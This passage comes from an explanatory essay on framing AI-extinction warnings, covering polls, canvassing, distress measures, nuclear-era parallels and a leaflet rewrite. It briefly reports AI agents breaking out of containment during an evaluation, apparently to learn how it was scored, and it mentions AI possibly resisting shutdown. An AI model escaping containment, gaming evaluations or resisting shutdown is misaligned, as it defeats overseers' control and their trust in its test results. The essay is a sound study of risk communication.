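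Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. In July they had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture, but now they found it plausible. Several mentioned films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*. Engagious had expected to win trust by starting with current problems and then moving on to catastrophe. It concluded that this order helped but that people also needed an example of something that had already happened.

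The script that Engagious recommends begins with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then describes the break-in, moves on to possible catastrophes, and ends by proposing specific rules. A rival script full of promises about health, food and prosperity did not convince participants.

This is suggestive evidence at best. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, but its summary doesn't include the number of participants, any scores or the client's name. The firm tests messages commercially, so it has an interest in showing that a rewrite worked. Between rounds, it also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a few more weeks of AI news, could have contributed to the result.

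Search data also suggest that people respond to particular events. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero when the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction and during an international summit on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, which led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. But searches follow the news closely, and someone who looks up a subject may never write a letter about it.

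Commentators at *The Argument* expect events to matter more than wording. In a discussion of the magazine's poll, Jain compared AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters rank AI higher. If so, campaigners may achieve most by having a workable law ready when an incident occurs.

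A frightened audience can also read too much into an incident. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The break-in is good evidence that companies can fail to contain their systems, but much weaker evidence that such systems would try to kill anyone. A leaflet that blurred the two claims would overstate its case.

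### What canvassers heard

Volunteers who talked to voters in person during 2026 report more public interest than the priority polls show. One of them, who had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, campaigned that spring for Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. About 90% of voters stayed to the end of the conversation, and the volunteer estimated that four to eight an hour became noticeably more likely to vote for Bores. The volunteer had not seen any other issue hold voters' attention so well.

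The volunteer rarely mentioned extinction, and usually said that people could lose control of AI, that its developers do not understand how it works, and that companies are racing each other. Voters did not have to agree that extinction was a bigger problem than unemployment, and the volunteer suspected that telling them everyone would die soon would only demotivate them.

Sceptics doubted that the voters and the canvasser were talking about the same danger. To many people, losing control of AI means that an employer or a government uses it against them, not that machines take over. The AP-NORC result on human control is ambiguous in the same way, since a worker whose boss uses software to set her shifts could want AI under human control without having thought about extinction. One person who replied to the volunteer said that ordinary people do ask whether AI will take over the world, but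 take the threat to jobs more seriously.

These reports are weaker evidence than the polls because the canvasser worked in a highly educated district, scored the conversations alone, and counted only people who had stopped to talk. But the reports suggest that voters who never name AI in a survey may be glad to discuss it when someone else raises it.

### The case for starting from present harms

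People who favour starting with jobs or children are often just as worried about extinction as people who want to talk about it directly. Trippenbach and colleagues, who are among them, argue that politicians will not resist the AI industry's lobbying unless voters care, and that voters will care first about harms they recognise. Public anger about chatbots' effects on teenagers could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same rules against larger dangers.

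Trippenbach and colleagues take environmental policy as their model, though they treat it as an illustration and do not predict that AI will follow the same course. People who worried about dirty air, vanishing species or energy supplies came to see these as parts of one subject, and governments built lasting institutions to deal with it. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that campaigns could stop at age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which calm the public without giving the government any new ability to test or restrain advanced AI. Opponents could also dismiss the effort as a moral panic.

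### The case for naming extinction

People who want extinction named plainly see that risk of stalling as the main problem. Suppose five thousand parents write to a senator about chatbots and she gets an age limit passed. The parents are satisfied, the senator can claim a success, and a company can still build a system that nobody knows how to control. The campaign would have drawn attention to AI and used it up on a rule that does nothing about extinction. The Bores volunteer likewise considered a ban on medical advice from chatbots irrelevant to existential risk.

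An alliance built on harms other than extinction might also break up when it is most needed. One campaigner expects that halting advanced AI would cause a recession. If so, people who joined to protect their jobs could end up opposing the halt. Supporters who had heard about extinction from the start would at least know why campaigners were asking them to accept a recession.

Voters may also be more willing to hear about extinction directly than the message test suggests. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled, and 84% wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, before the break-in and before the warnings of September 2026, so extinction might rank higher now.

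The polls also weaken the case for talking about extinction. If a quarter of voters already think extinction is likely and still rank other issues higher, warning them about it again is unlikely to change much. They may need a reason to think that the danger is close and that a particular law would reduce it.

### Fitting the subject to the law

Campaigners can settle much of the disagreement over which subject to choose by asking whether their proposed law would reduce the harm their leaflet describes. Jobs came first in the message test, but a law that makes companies test for dangerous abilities would not keep a truck driver in work. He could agree with the leaflet about unemployment and still see no reason to write in support of the law. Harm to children fits the law well only if the tests cover how chatbots treat young users as well as weapons and hacking.

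The break-in fits better, but it happened during an evaluation, so an opponent could say that testing caused it. The campaigner can answer by asking for rules on how companies contain their systems during tests and how quickly they report failures. Those rules would also help against more dangerous systems later, and she can explain why in a sentence about people losing control of AI.

A campaigner who wants a pause mainly because of extinction risk still has to mention that risk, but she can describe the break-in first.

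## Estimating how much distress a warning causes

The fear-appeal trials show that frightening messages do frighten people, but most measured fear only on the same day, so they can't show whether it lasts. To weigh the distress caused by mentioning extinction against any support it builds for a law, a campaigner would need to know how many readers go on to lose sleep, miss work or fall ill, and how many would have done so anyway.

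### How researchers measure distress

Researchers often start with the short questionnaires that doctors use to screen patients. On the GAD-7, which measures general anxiety, people say how often in the past two weeks seven problems have bothered them, such as "worrying too much about different things". Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 21. The PHQ-9 measures depression the same way, with nine items, including one about feeling like a failure, and a maximum of 27. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes both.

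Doctors commonly treat a GAD-7 score of 10 or more as a reason to assess a patient further. When Robert Spitzer and colleagues introduced the questionnaire in 2006, that cut-off correctly identified 89% of patients with generalised anxiety disorder and wrongly flagged 18% of those without it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 leaflet readers have the disorder. The cut-off would flag about 45 of them, along with 171 of the other 950, so about one in five flagged readers would have the disorder.

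Neither questionnaire records what people are worried about. A reader's score may rise by four points because they are frightened of AI or because they are waiting for a biopsy result. Climate researchers have therefore written scales that measure distress about climate change specifically.

The psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published the Climate Change Anxiety Scale in 2020. Some of its 13 main items cover impaired thoughts and feelings, such as finding it hard to concentrate or sleep because of climate change. The rest cover impaired daily functioning, such as finding it hard to have fun with friends or finish work. *Measurement of Eco-Anxiety in the Chinese Context* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of the items on thoughts and feelings are about fear, anxiety or worry, so someone who dreads climate change every day but sleeps and works normally would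 get a low score.

The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale covers both the fear and the impairment. It has 13 items and takes its two-week period and 0-to-3 scoring from the GAD-7. Its four parts are affective symptoms, rumination (being unable to stop thinking about something), behavioural symptoms, and anxiety about one's own effect on the planet. The table gives scores for two invented people.

| Part of the scale, with an example | Maximum | Maya | Tom |
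|---|---|---|---|
| Affective symptoms: feeling afraid | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Rumination: unable to stop thinking about losses to the environment | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Behavioural symptoms: difficulty sleeping | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Personal impact: anxiety about the effect of one's own behaviour | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 18 | 18 |

Maya is frightened nearly every day but sleeps, works and sees her friends as usual. Tom is much less frightened but struggles with all three. They could get the same total score on an eco-anxiety questionnaire that adds fear and difficulty with daily life together, and a researcher who published only the totals would report that they were equally eco-anxious.

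People who report distress about the environment may be wrong about its cause. Henschel, Franke and Jagla-Franke (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the German Hogg Eco-Anxiety scale*, gave the scale to 322 German-speaking adults, along with questionnaires on general psychological distress, self-efficacy and social support. When the researchers considered all three together, only general distress predicted eco-anxiety. Distressed people may blame the environment for how they feel, or fear for the environment may cause wider distress, and a single survey of volunteers cannot show which. The problem gets worse as scales include more symptoms. Wang and colleagues added physical symptoms, including tinnitus, to a Chinese version after interviewing 17 adults, but few people can know whether the state of the planet is causing their tinnitus.

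### How common climate distress is

The best-known figures come from a 2021 survey by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues, who questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives, and over half agreed that humanity is doomed.

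The 45% counts participants who said that climate feelings had a bad effect on at least one part of life, from a list that included eating, sleeping, concentrating, school, having fun and relationships. That could mean anything from enjoying a beach holiday less to failing exams. Journalists have often treated the figure as a measure of illness, but a diagnosis depends on how long the trouble has lasted and whether it has other causes. The researchers asked about neither, and no clinician interviewed anyone. Young people in India, the Philippines and Nigeria reported far more effect on daily life than those in Britain or the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real exposure to floods and heat, but online panels in poorer countries also tend to miss people without good internet access.

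Questions about frequency suggest less distress. In the ten-country survey by Hickman's team, most young people in Portugal said they were very or extremely worried. *Validating a measure for eco-anxiety in Portuguese young adults* (Sampaio, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 623 Portuguese students aged 18 to 25 who completed the Hogg scale the following spring. Their average answers to the three items about sleep, socialising and work ranged from 0.42 to 0.60, where 0 means "not at all" and 1 means "several of the days". The students were volunteers and four-fifths were women, so they may not represent young Portuguese people generally. Averages this low could still include a few students who scored 3 on every item.

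When 200 of these students answered again seven to ten days later, their scores for disrupted sleep, work and socialising agreed only moderately with their earlier ones (0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A single survey is therefore a poor guide to who will still be struggling a month later.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that worry is common but have shown less about how much of it is severe. In 2024, Eric Lewandowski and colleagues reported that 58% of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 38% said their feelings about it hurt their daily lives. They asked much the same kind of question as Hickman's team, so the result has the same weakness. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues gave the Climate Change Anxiety Scale to British adults and found that most were worried but few scored high for climate anxiety.

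Following the same people over time is more informative. Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando tracked more than 2,000 Australians from the age of 10 or 11 to 18 or 19. About one in eight worried a lot about climate change throughout. At the end, this group had more symptoms of depression than those with moderate worry, but those whose worry had grown over the years did not. So persistent worry may be a better warning sign than strong worry at one moment, although depression could also have kept some people worrying.

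These surveys record how people feel after years of news, school lessons and hot summers. None of them measures the effect of a warning, because nobody knows how the same people would have felt without the campaigns.

### What happened after *The Day After*

Researchers could measure distress about nuclear war in an earlier test, by questioning people before and after a single frightening broadcast. On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which shows missiles destroying Kansas City and survivors dying of radiation sickness. Some psychologists had predicted lasting harm, especially to children, and ABC opened telephone lines staffed by counsellors.

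Many viewers felt upset or low afterwards, but the predicted wave of breakdowns did not happen. William Adams and colleagues interviewed Americans by telephone shortly before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Other researchers found that viewers thought about nuclear war more and felt worse about the prospect of surviving one. Some viewers said they intended to do more to oppose nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence that many did. In a 1987 review of research on nuclear attitudes, the psychologist Susan Fiske concluded that ordinary Americans thought nuclear war would be horrible, but rarely worried about it and did almost nothing about it.

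These studies may understate the distress the film caused. Newspapers and schools had discussed it for weeks, so some viewers were probably frightened before researchers took their "before" measurement. People also chose whether to watch, and the most anxious may have stayed away. Most researchers followed viewers for only days or weeks, so they could not tell whether a child's nightmares lasted until spring.

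President Ronald Reagan's reaction may have mattered more than the average viewer's. He saw the film a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The film may have helped change his mind, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and a new Soviet leader made the treaty possible.

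### Children who expected nuclear war

Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack collected questionnaires from 1,151 American school students. Many wrote that the nuclear threat made them pessimistic about the future, and some said it had affected their thoughts about marriage and having children. But the sample was not random, and because all the questions were about nuclear matters, even students who rarely thought about war were prompted to write something gloomy.

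Better surveys still found widespread worry. In an annual national study of American high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose about fourfold between the mid-1970s and 1982, to roughly 30%. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor listed nuclear war among twenty possible worries so that the Californian teenagers they surveyed would not guess the study's focus. Nuclear war still ranked near the top, though behind the death of a parent.

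Eric Chivian and colleagues found that Soviet teenagers worried about nuclear war more than American teenagers did, but were more confident that people could prevent it. Soviet officials had approved the research and taught an optimistic line on peace, so the teenagers may have been repeating what they had learned at school. If their answers were sincere, they suggest that children can fear a danger and still believe that adults will deal with it.

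The most worrying result comes from Finland, where Kari Poikolainen and colleagues surveyed high-school students shortly before the 1991 Gulf War and again about five years later. As young adults, students who had often feared nuclear war had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety. The follow-up showed that the fear came first, but anxious teenagers are likely both to fear war and to become ill later, so the fear may have been an early sign of a disorder rather than its cause.

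### Distress about extinction by AI

Researchers have asked many people whether AI might destroy humanity, but very few whether the thought distresses them. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful. A person can think AI is likely to destroy humanity and still use chatbots and feel little distress.

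Asking about worry gives lower figures. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". But the researchers collected the answers in June 2023, before the warnings and incidents of 2026, and half the participants had just spent at least ten minutes chatting to an AI system, which may have made AI seem friendlier.

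Fear of extinction is also hard to separate from other worries about AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. described an October 2025 survey in which 403 American adults rated 16 concerns, including job losses, deepfakes and superintelligence. People who were more concerned about one subject tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. So if a survey found that people who fear extinction sleep badly, worry about their jobs might explain some of the lost sleep. In the October survey, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Concern for society may be easier to put aside than concern for oneself, but the survey did not measure distress.

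Existing scales don't solve the problem of estimating this distress. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) includes a new 13-item "AI Anxiety" scale with five parts: competence with AI, jobs, the stress of adapting, privacy, and the possibility that AI tools become conscious. None of these parts covers human extinction, so someone preoccupied with it could still get a low score.

Clinicians' accounts suggest that more people are bringing fears about AI to therapy. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who told the *New York Times* that clients' worries about AI had become a regular part of her working day. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that clients outside the technology industry had these fears too. Her account is good evidence that such clients exist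 but not of how many there are, because therapists see people who have sought help, and a Silicon Valley therapist sees an unusual selection of them. Coleman says the number is likely to "rise exponentially" but gives no supporting data.

The word "existential" adds to the confusion because therapists often use it for a person's sense of meaning or identity. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a proposed condition, Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction, in which people who fear losing their work to AI feel worthless, helpless and resentful. The paper mentions "existential identity concerns" among the possible complications. The condition is not an official diagnosis and does not concern extinction. A translator who tells her therapist that AI has made her life pointless is in existential distress in this sense, even if she is sure humanity will survive.

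KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reported that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. The figure comes from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and so has a commercial interest in the result. It covers anxiety about AI in general, so it doesn't give a useful estimate of fear of extinction.

Some people also become ill after long conversations with chatbots, which may encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. They need help with harm from a product, and counting them among those harmed by extinction warnings would overstate the harm that campaigners do. The two causes can overlap, since a chatbot might reinforce someone's belief that the end is near, and a clinician would then have to ask where the belief came from.

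### People who changed their lives or turned to violence

A few people have cited the danger of extinction as their reason for drastic decisions. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", she told *Forbes*, as Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reported. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. She went to work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, according to *Forbes*. In September 2025 one protester went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and another outside Google DeepMind's in London. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic a year later and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with his warning.

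These decisions alone don't show whether someone was ill or even unusually distressed. Leaving university to work on the danger was a reasonable choice if Blair's estimate of it was right, though she may have given up a degree for nothing if it was wrong. To judge her distress, an outsider would need to know how she slept, how she made the decision and whether she could still change her mind.

The gravest case is an attack in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. The bomb set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Officers found a document on Moreno-Gama that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano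 and Oyekanmi, 2026). The document, headed "Your Last Warning", also called for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026).

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI, both condemned the attack.

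If the allegations are true, he justified the attack partly with ideas about extinction, but those ideas may not have caused it. Someone in a psychotic state often builds delusions from whatever is in the news, and might have chosen another target in another year. Alternatively, warnings may have given an unwell young man a purpose and a list of enemies. The court may establish what he did without determining which explanation is closer to the truth.

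The case is even weaker evidence of how common such violence is. In the September 2026 *Politico* poll, according to SmarterArticles, 17% of American adults thought it almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity. That is more than 40 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But even a very rare reaction matters when a campaigner's message reaches tens of millions, so she has good reason to avoid calling executives murderers or hinting that ordinary politics has failed.

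### Who is most at risk, and what nobody has measured

People who are already anxious or distressed are probably most at risk from an extinction warning. General distress was the strongest predictor of eco-anxiety in Henschel and colleagues' survey, and Guingrich and Graziano found that lonelier and more neurotic people viewed AI more negatively. Women report somewhat more eco-anxiety than men in many but not all studies, and Travis M. found slightly more concern about AI among women. But all the demographic traits in that survey together explained only 8% of the differences in concern, so a campaigner couldn't use them to identify vulnerable readers.

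The effect of age is harder to judge, because studies of eco-anxiety disagree about whether younger people have more of it, and research on AI distress has mostly involved adults. The fourteen-year-old who finds the leaflet at home may have nobody to ask whether it is right. That is a good reason for caution, but it is an inference from her situation and isn't based on data about teenagers who have read about AI extinction.

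No established scale measures fear of AI extinction, so there is no sound estimate of how many people it impairs. The largest gap in the evidence is how a particular warning affects people afterwards. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's sleep, concentration and ability to work before they read the warning and for weeks afterwards, and compare the results with those of people who read something else. The AI message experiments mostly recorded beliefs and policy views within minutes of reading.

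Even a good experiment could miss a rare harm. Suppose 2% of people have severe symptoms in a given month and a leaflet raises that to 2.1%. Among 100,000 readers, that is 100 more people with severe symptoms. Researchers would need more than 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A trial with 1,000 in each could show that a leaflet does not make most readers miserable, but it could not reliably detect an increase this small.

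## Writing a warning and testing it for benefit and harm

Because a trial of ordinary size would miss a small rise in severe distress, a campaigner can't count on testing to catch every harm her leaflet does. She has to take out needless fear while she is writing. Imagine that a volunteer sends her this draft in support of the AI testing law:

> Experts agree that AI is about to wipe out the human race. By 2030, machines a thousand times cleverer than us will hunt down every man, woman and child. Picture your daughter's face when the lights go out. The companies know, and the politicians don't care. Wake up before it's too late!

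A writer can revise a warning in five steps. She states the claim and who holds it, gives the probability and its uncertainty, explains how the harm would happen, names an action and the evidence that it helps, and cuts any frightening content that adds no information.

### The claim and who holds it

The draft's first sentence is false, because experts disagree widely. This is an easy mistake to make, since lists of worried experts often mix different claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither estimate was only about extinction. The proposal adds that 38% of surveyed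 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, but they were asked to assume that someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task.

A campaigner who quotes a figure should therefore say who was asked and what the question was. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, while the median among the Harvard audience, who were asked almost the same question before the book talk, was 50%. Kestin and Soares think the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, as well as small changes in the question and two more years of progress in AI. A leaflet that quoted the 50% without describing the audience would mislead its readers.

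Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey behind the 5% figure framed its questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that researchers answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and that the median was about 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is a good answer to complaints about the wording of any single question. But people can give consistent answers and still be poor forecasters, so the leaflet should call the figure an opinion, not a measurement.

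A chatbot is a bad source for the risk estimate in a warning. Of the explanations Kauk collected from AI models for their estimates, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A campaigner who quotes both a chatbot and the 2023 survey might therefore be counting the same opinions twice.

### The probability and its range

Many scientists and journalists worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some people read only a single figure. Others read the figure with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

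*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures. The first experiment covered 10,519 people in 12 countries. The second asked 2,309 British adults about daily deaths, and half of them read a forecast for the following week. The table shows how much people trusted the number, and higher scores mean more trust.

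| Experiment | Single figure | Figure with a range | Figure that "could be somewhat higher or lower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

The range lowered trust little or not at all, and the vague sentence lowered it more. In these three experiments, a range never detectably lowered trust in the people who produced the figure. The campaigner can therefore write "5%, with nine in ten answers between 0% and 70%", and should avoid "nobody knows exactly how likely this is".

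These results may not fully carry over to AI. Neither team tested a range as wide as 0% to 70%, or one that came from disagreement among experts. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who read a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. But van der Bles warned in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may feel misled when journalists report uncertain estimates as absolutes.

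A warning needs only one range for an uncertain outcome, and after giving it the campaigner should move on to what the reader can do. The columnist Mark Buchanan describes climate research by the psychologist Lauren Howe, who found that putting numerical limits on uncertainty helps scientists reach non-experts. But when scientists add that the true outcome might fall outside those limits, people struggle to see how anyone could act on the information.

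### Dates and false alarms

The phrase "by 2030" is the part of the draft most likely to embarrass her. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Their median answer was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, as nearly all of the experts expect, readers may remember the leaflet as a false alarm.

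Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that people only see apocalyptic forecasts fail. A weather forecaster who is sometimes wrong can still build a record of correct forecasts, but nobody would be alive to credit a correct forecast of extinction. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the forecast dates had passed, and about 43% of the forecasts had mentioned no uncertainty, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had fewer search results online, so campaigners who acknowledge it may get less attention.

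It also protects her. If she writes that there is a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and none happens, she will have told people that this was 99% likely.

Research on weather warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. But the researchers also cite a study that found tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms.

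LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people use sometimes-wrong advice to decide, over a series of simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads. People who got more false alarms than usual (68% of the recommendations to salt, compared with 64%) followed the advice less, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Making false alarms slightly rarer than usual did not help. But when the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more and made better decisions.

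Warnings of extinction may lose their effect faster than tornado warnings, because some tornado warnings prove correct. False alarms can also frighten people without making them more ready to act. In the American town of Carnation, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded in error, a resident told Nautilus that she would probably feel a rush of panic at the next alarm but would wait to find out whether it was real.

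*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions of an eruption. Rode and Fischbeck advise making smaller forecasts that people can check. For AI, the campaigner could use another figure from the 2026 expert survey, a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Many of her readers will live to see whether such an event happens by then.

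### The mechanism, the action and the surplus fear

The draft says that machines will hunt people down but doesn't explain why. In his survey of AI models, Kauk distinguished four routes to disaster: someone might misuse AI, for example to make a deadly pathogen; companies or armies might race each other into deploying unsafe systems; a careless organisation might have an accident; or people might lose control of a system far more capable than they are. Explaining the route lets readers see whether a law requiring safety tests would block it. Such a law could help catch a system that gives instructions for making a pathogen, but would do less about two governments racing each other.

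It also lets readers judge the argument without relying on anyone's probability estimate. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an activist's essay, calls asking people for their p(doom) "a lousy epistemic process" and works through the reasons instead. The essay still concludes that the long-term risk of extinction is above 99%, so giving reasons does not guarantee a modest conclusion, but it does let readers identify which step they doubt.

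The draft's only call to action is to wake up. Fear-appeal research suggests explaining both how to take an action and why it would work. The campaigner should be as honest about the remedy as about the danger, and so should say what the law would not fix.

To find fear that adds no information, the writer can cross out each frightening phrase and ask whether the reader would now be wrong about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or what to do. Without the daughter's face, the reader knows just as much, and "every man, woman and child" only repeats the claim about the human race. But a warning about extinction has to keep the words "kill everyone", however unpleasant, because without them the reader would not know what the warning is about.

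### The paragraph rewritten

> Some AI researchers believe that future AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. A 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely this was. The middle answer was 5%, and nine in ten answers fell between 0% and 70%. Those who worry most argue that companies cannot reliably control what advanced AI will try to do, and that a system more capable than us might resist being switched off. On 3 March our state senate votes on a bill that would make companies test AI for dangerous abilities before selling it. Testing can change what companies do. In 2026 Anthropic held back a new model because it was so good at hacking. This bill alone would not make AI safe, since other states and countries need rules too. If you support it, you can write to Senator Ortiz before the vote. It takes about four minutes, and 2,300 people have already written.

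The bill, the senator and the letter count are invented, but the survey and the withheld model are real. Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily, so its decision shows that what a company knows about a model can affect its release, but not that a state could enforce the same result. The campaigner should make that distinction when a senator's aide asks about the decision.

The new paragraph is about three times as long as the old one, and a leaflet has little space. If she has to shorten it, she could drop the sentence about Anthropic, but she should keep the range, because "5%" alone makes researchers sound far more united than they are. The five steps work just as well for a leaflet that doesn't mention extinction, such as one about AI helping to make a pathogen.

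### Whether careful wording is too timid

Some campaigners would find the rewrite too timid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy argues for telling people this bluntly, on the grounds that many other groups already offer a diluted message, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will lead governments to take such a drastic step. MIRI accepts that some people may dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings as a result.

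In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares also gives a practical reason for advocates not to substitute a lesser worry for their real one. Soares writes that an advocate who fears extinction but talks about deepfakes will make arguments that seem slightly wrong, because she doesn't think deepfakes are the main problem. Listeners may then conclude that she is confused or hiding something.

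Soares's evidence that bluntness works is weak. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes advising the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to say more about extinction. They did not, and the governor vetoed a weakened version. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because politicians who opposed regulation talked about competition with China and protecting start-ups, as if nobody had mentioned extinction. He concedes that the episode fits both views.

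Soares puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one said they had no time. This is encouraging, but Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. A retired official who has read the whole book may also react very differently from a voter who has read one paragraph. Soares and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in political persuasion.

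The moral case for candour is stronger and holds even if candour loses votes. A reader deciding whether to support a law is entitled to know what the campaigner believes. If the campaigner thinks the chance of extinction is one in three, calling it "small" is a lie. When giving that figure, the campaigner should add that most researchers in the 2023 survey gave a lower one.

But candour doesn't require her to frighten people as much as possible. She can leave out the daughter's face without hiding any belief. Softening a message to persuade people is more dangerous than softening it to spare them distress, because it usually misleads them about what she thinks or wants.

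MIRI's rules for writers are similar to the five steps. MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* asks them to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants "(and no more)", label conjecture, express uncertainty and avoid weak arguments. Soares says that his term "cowardice" refers to a message's content, not its tone, and that arrogance can cause a backlash. Much of the disagreement about tone is therefore about how great the danger is. Two people who put the risk at 95% and 5% could both follow MIRI's rules and write very different leaflets.

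### Designing a trial

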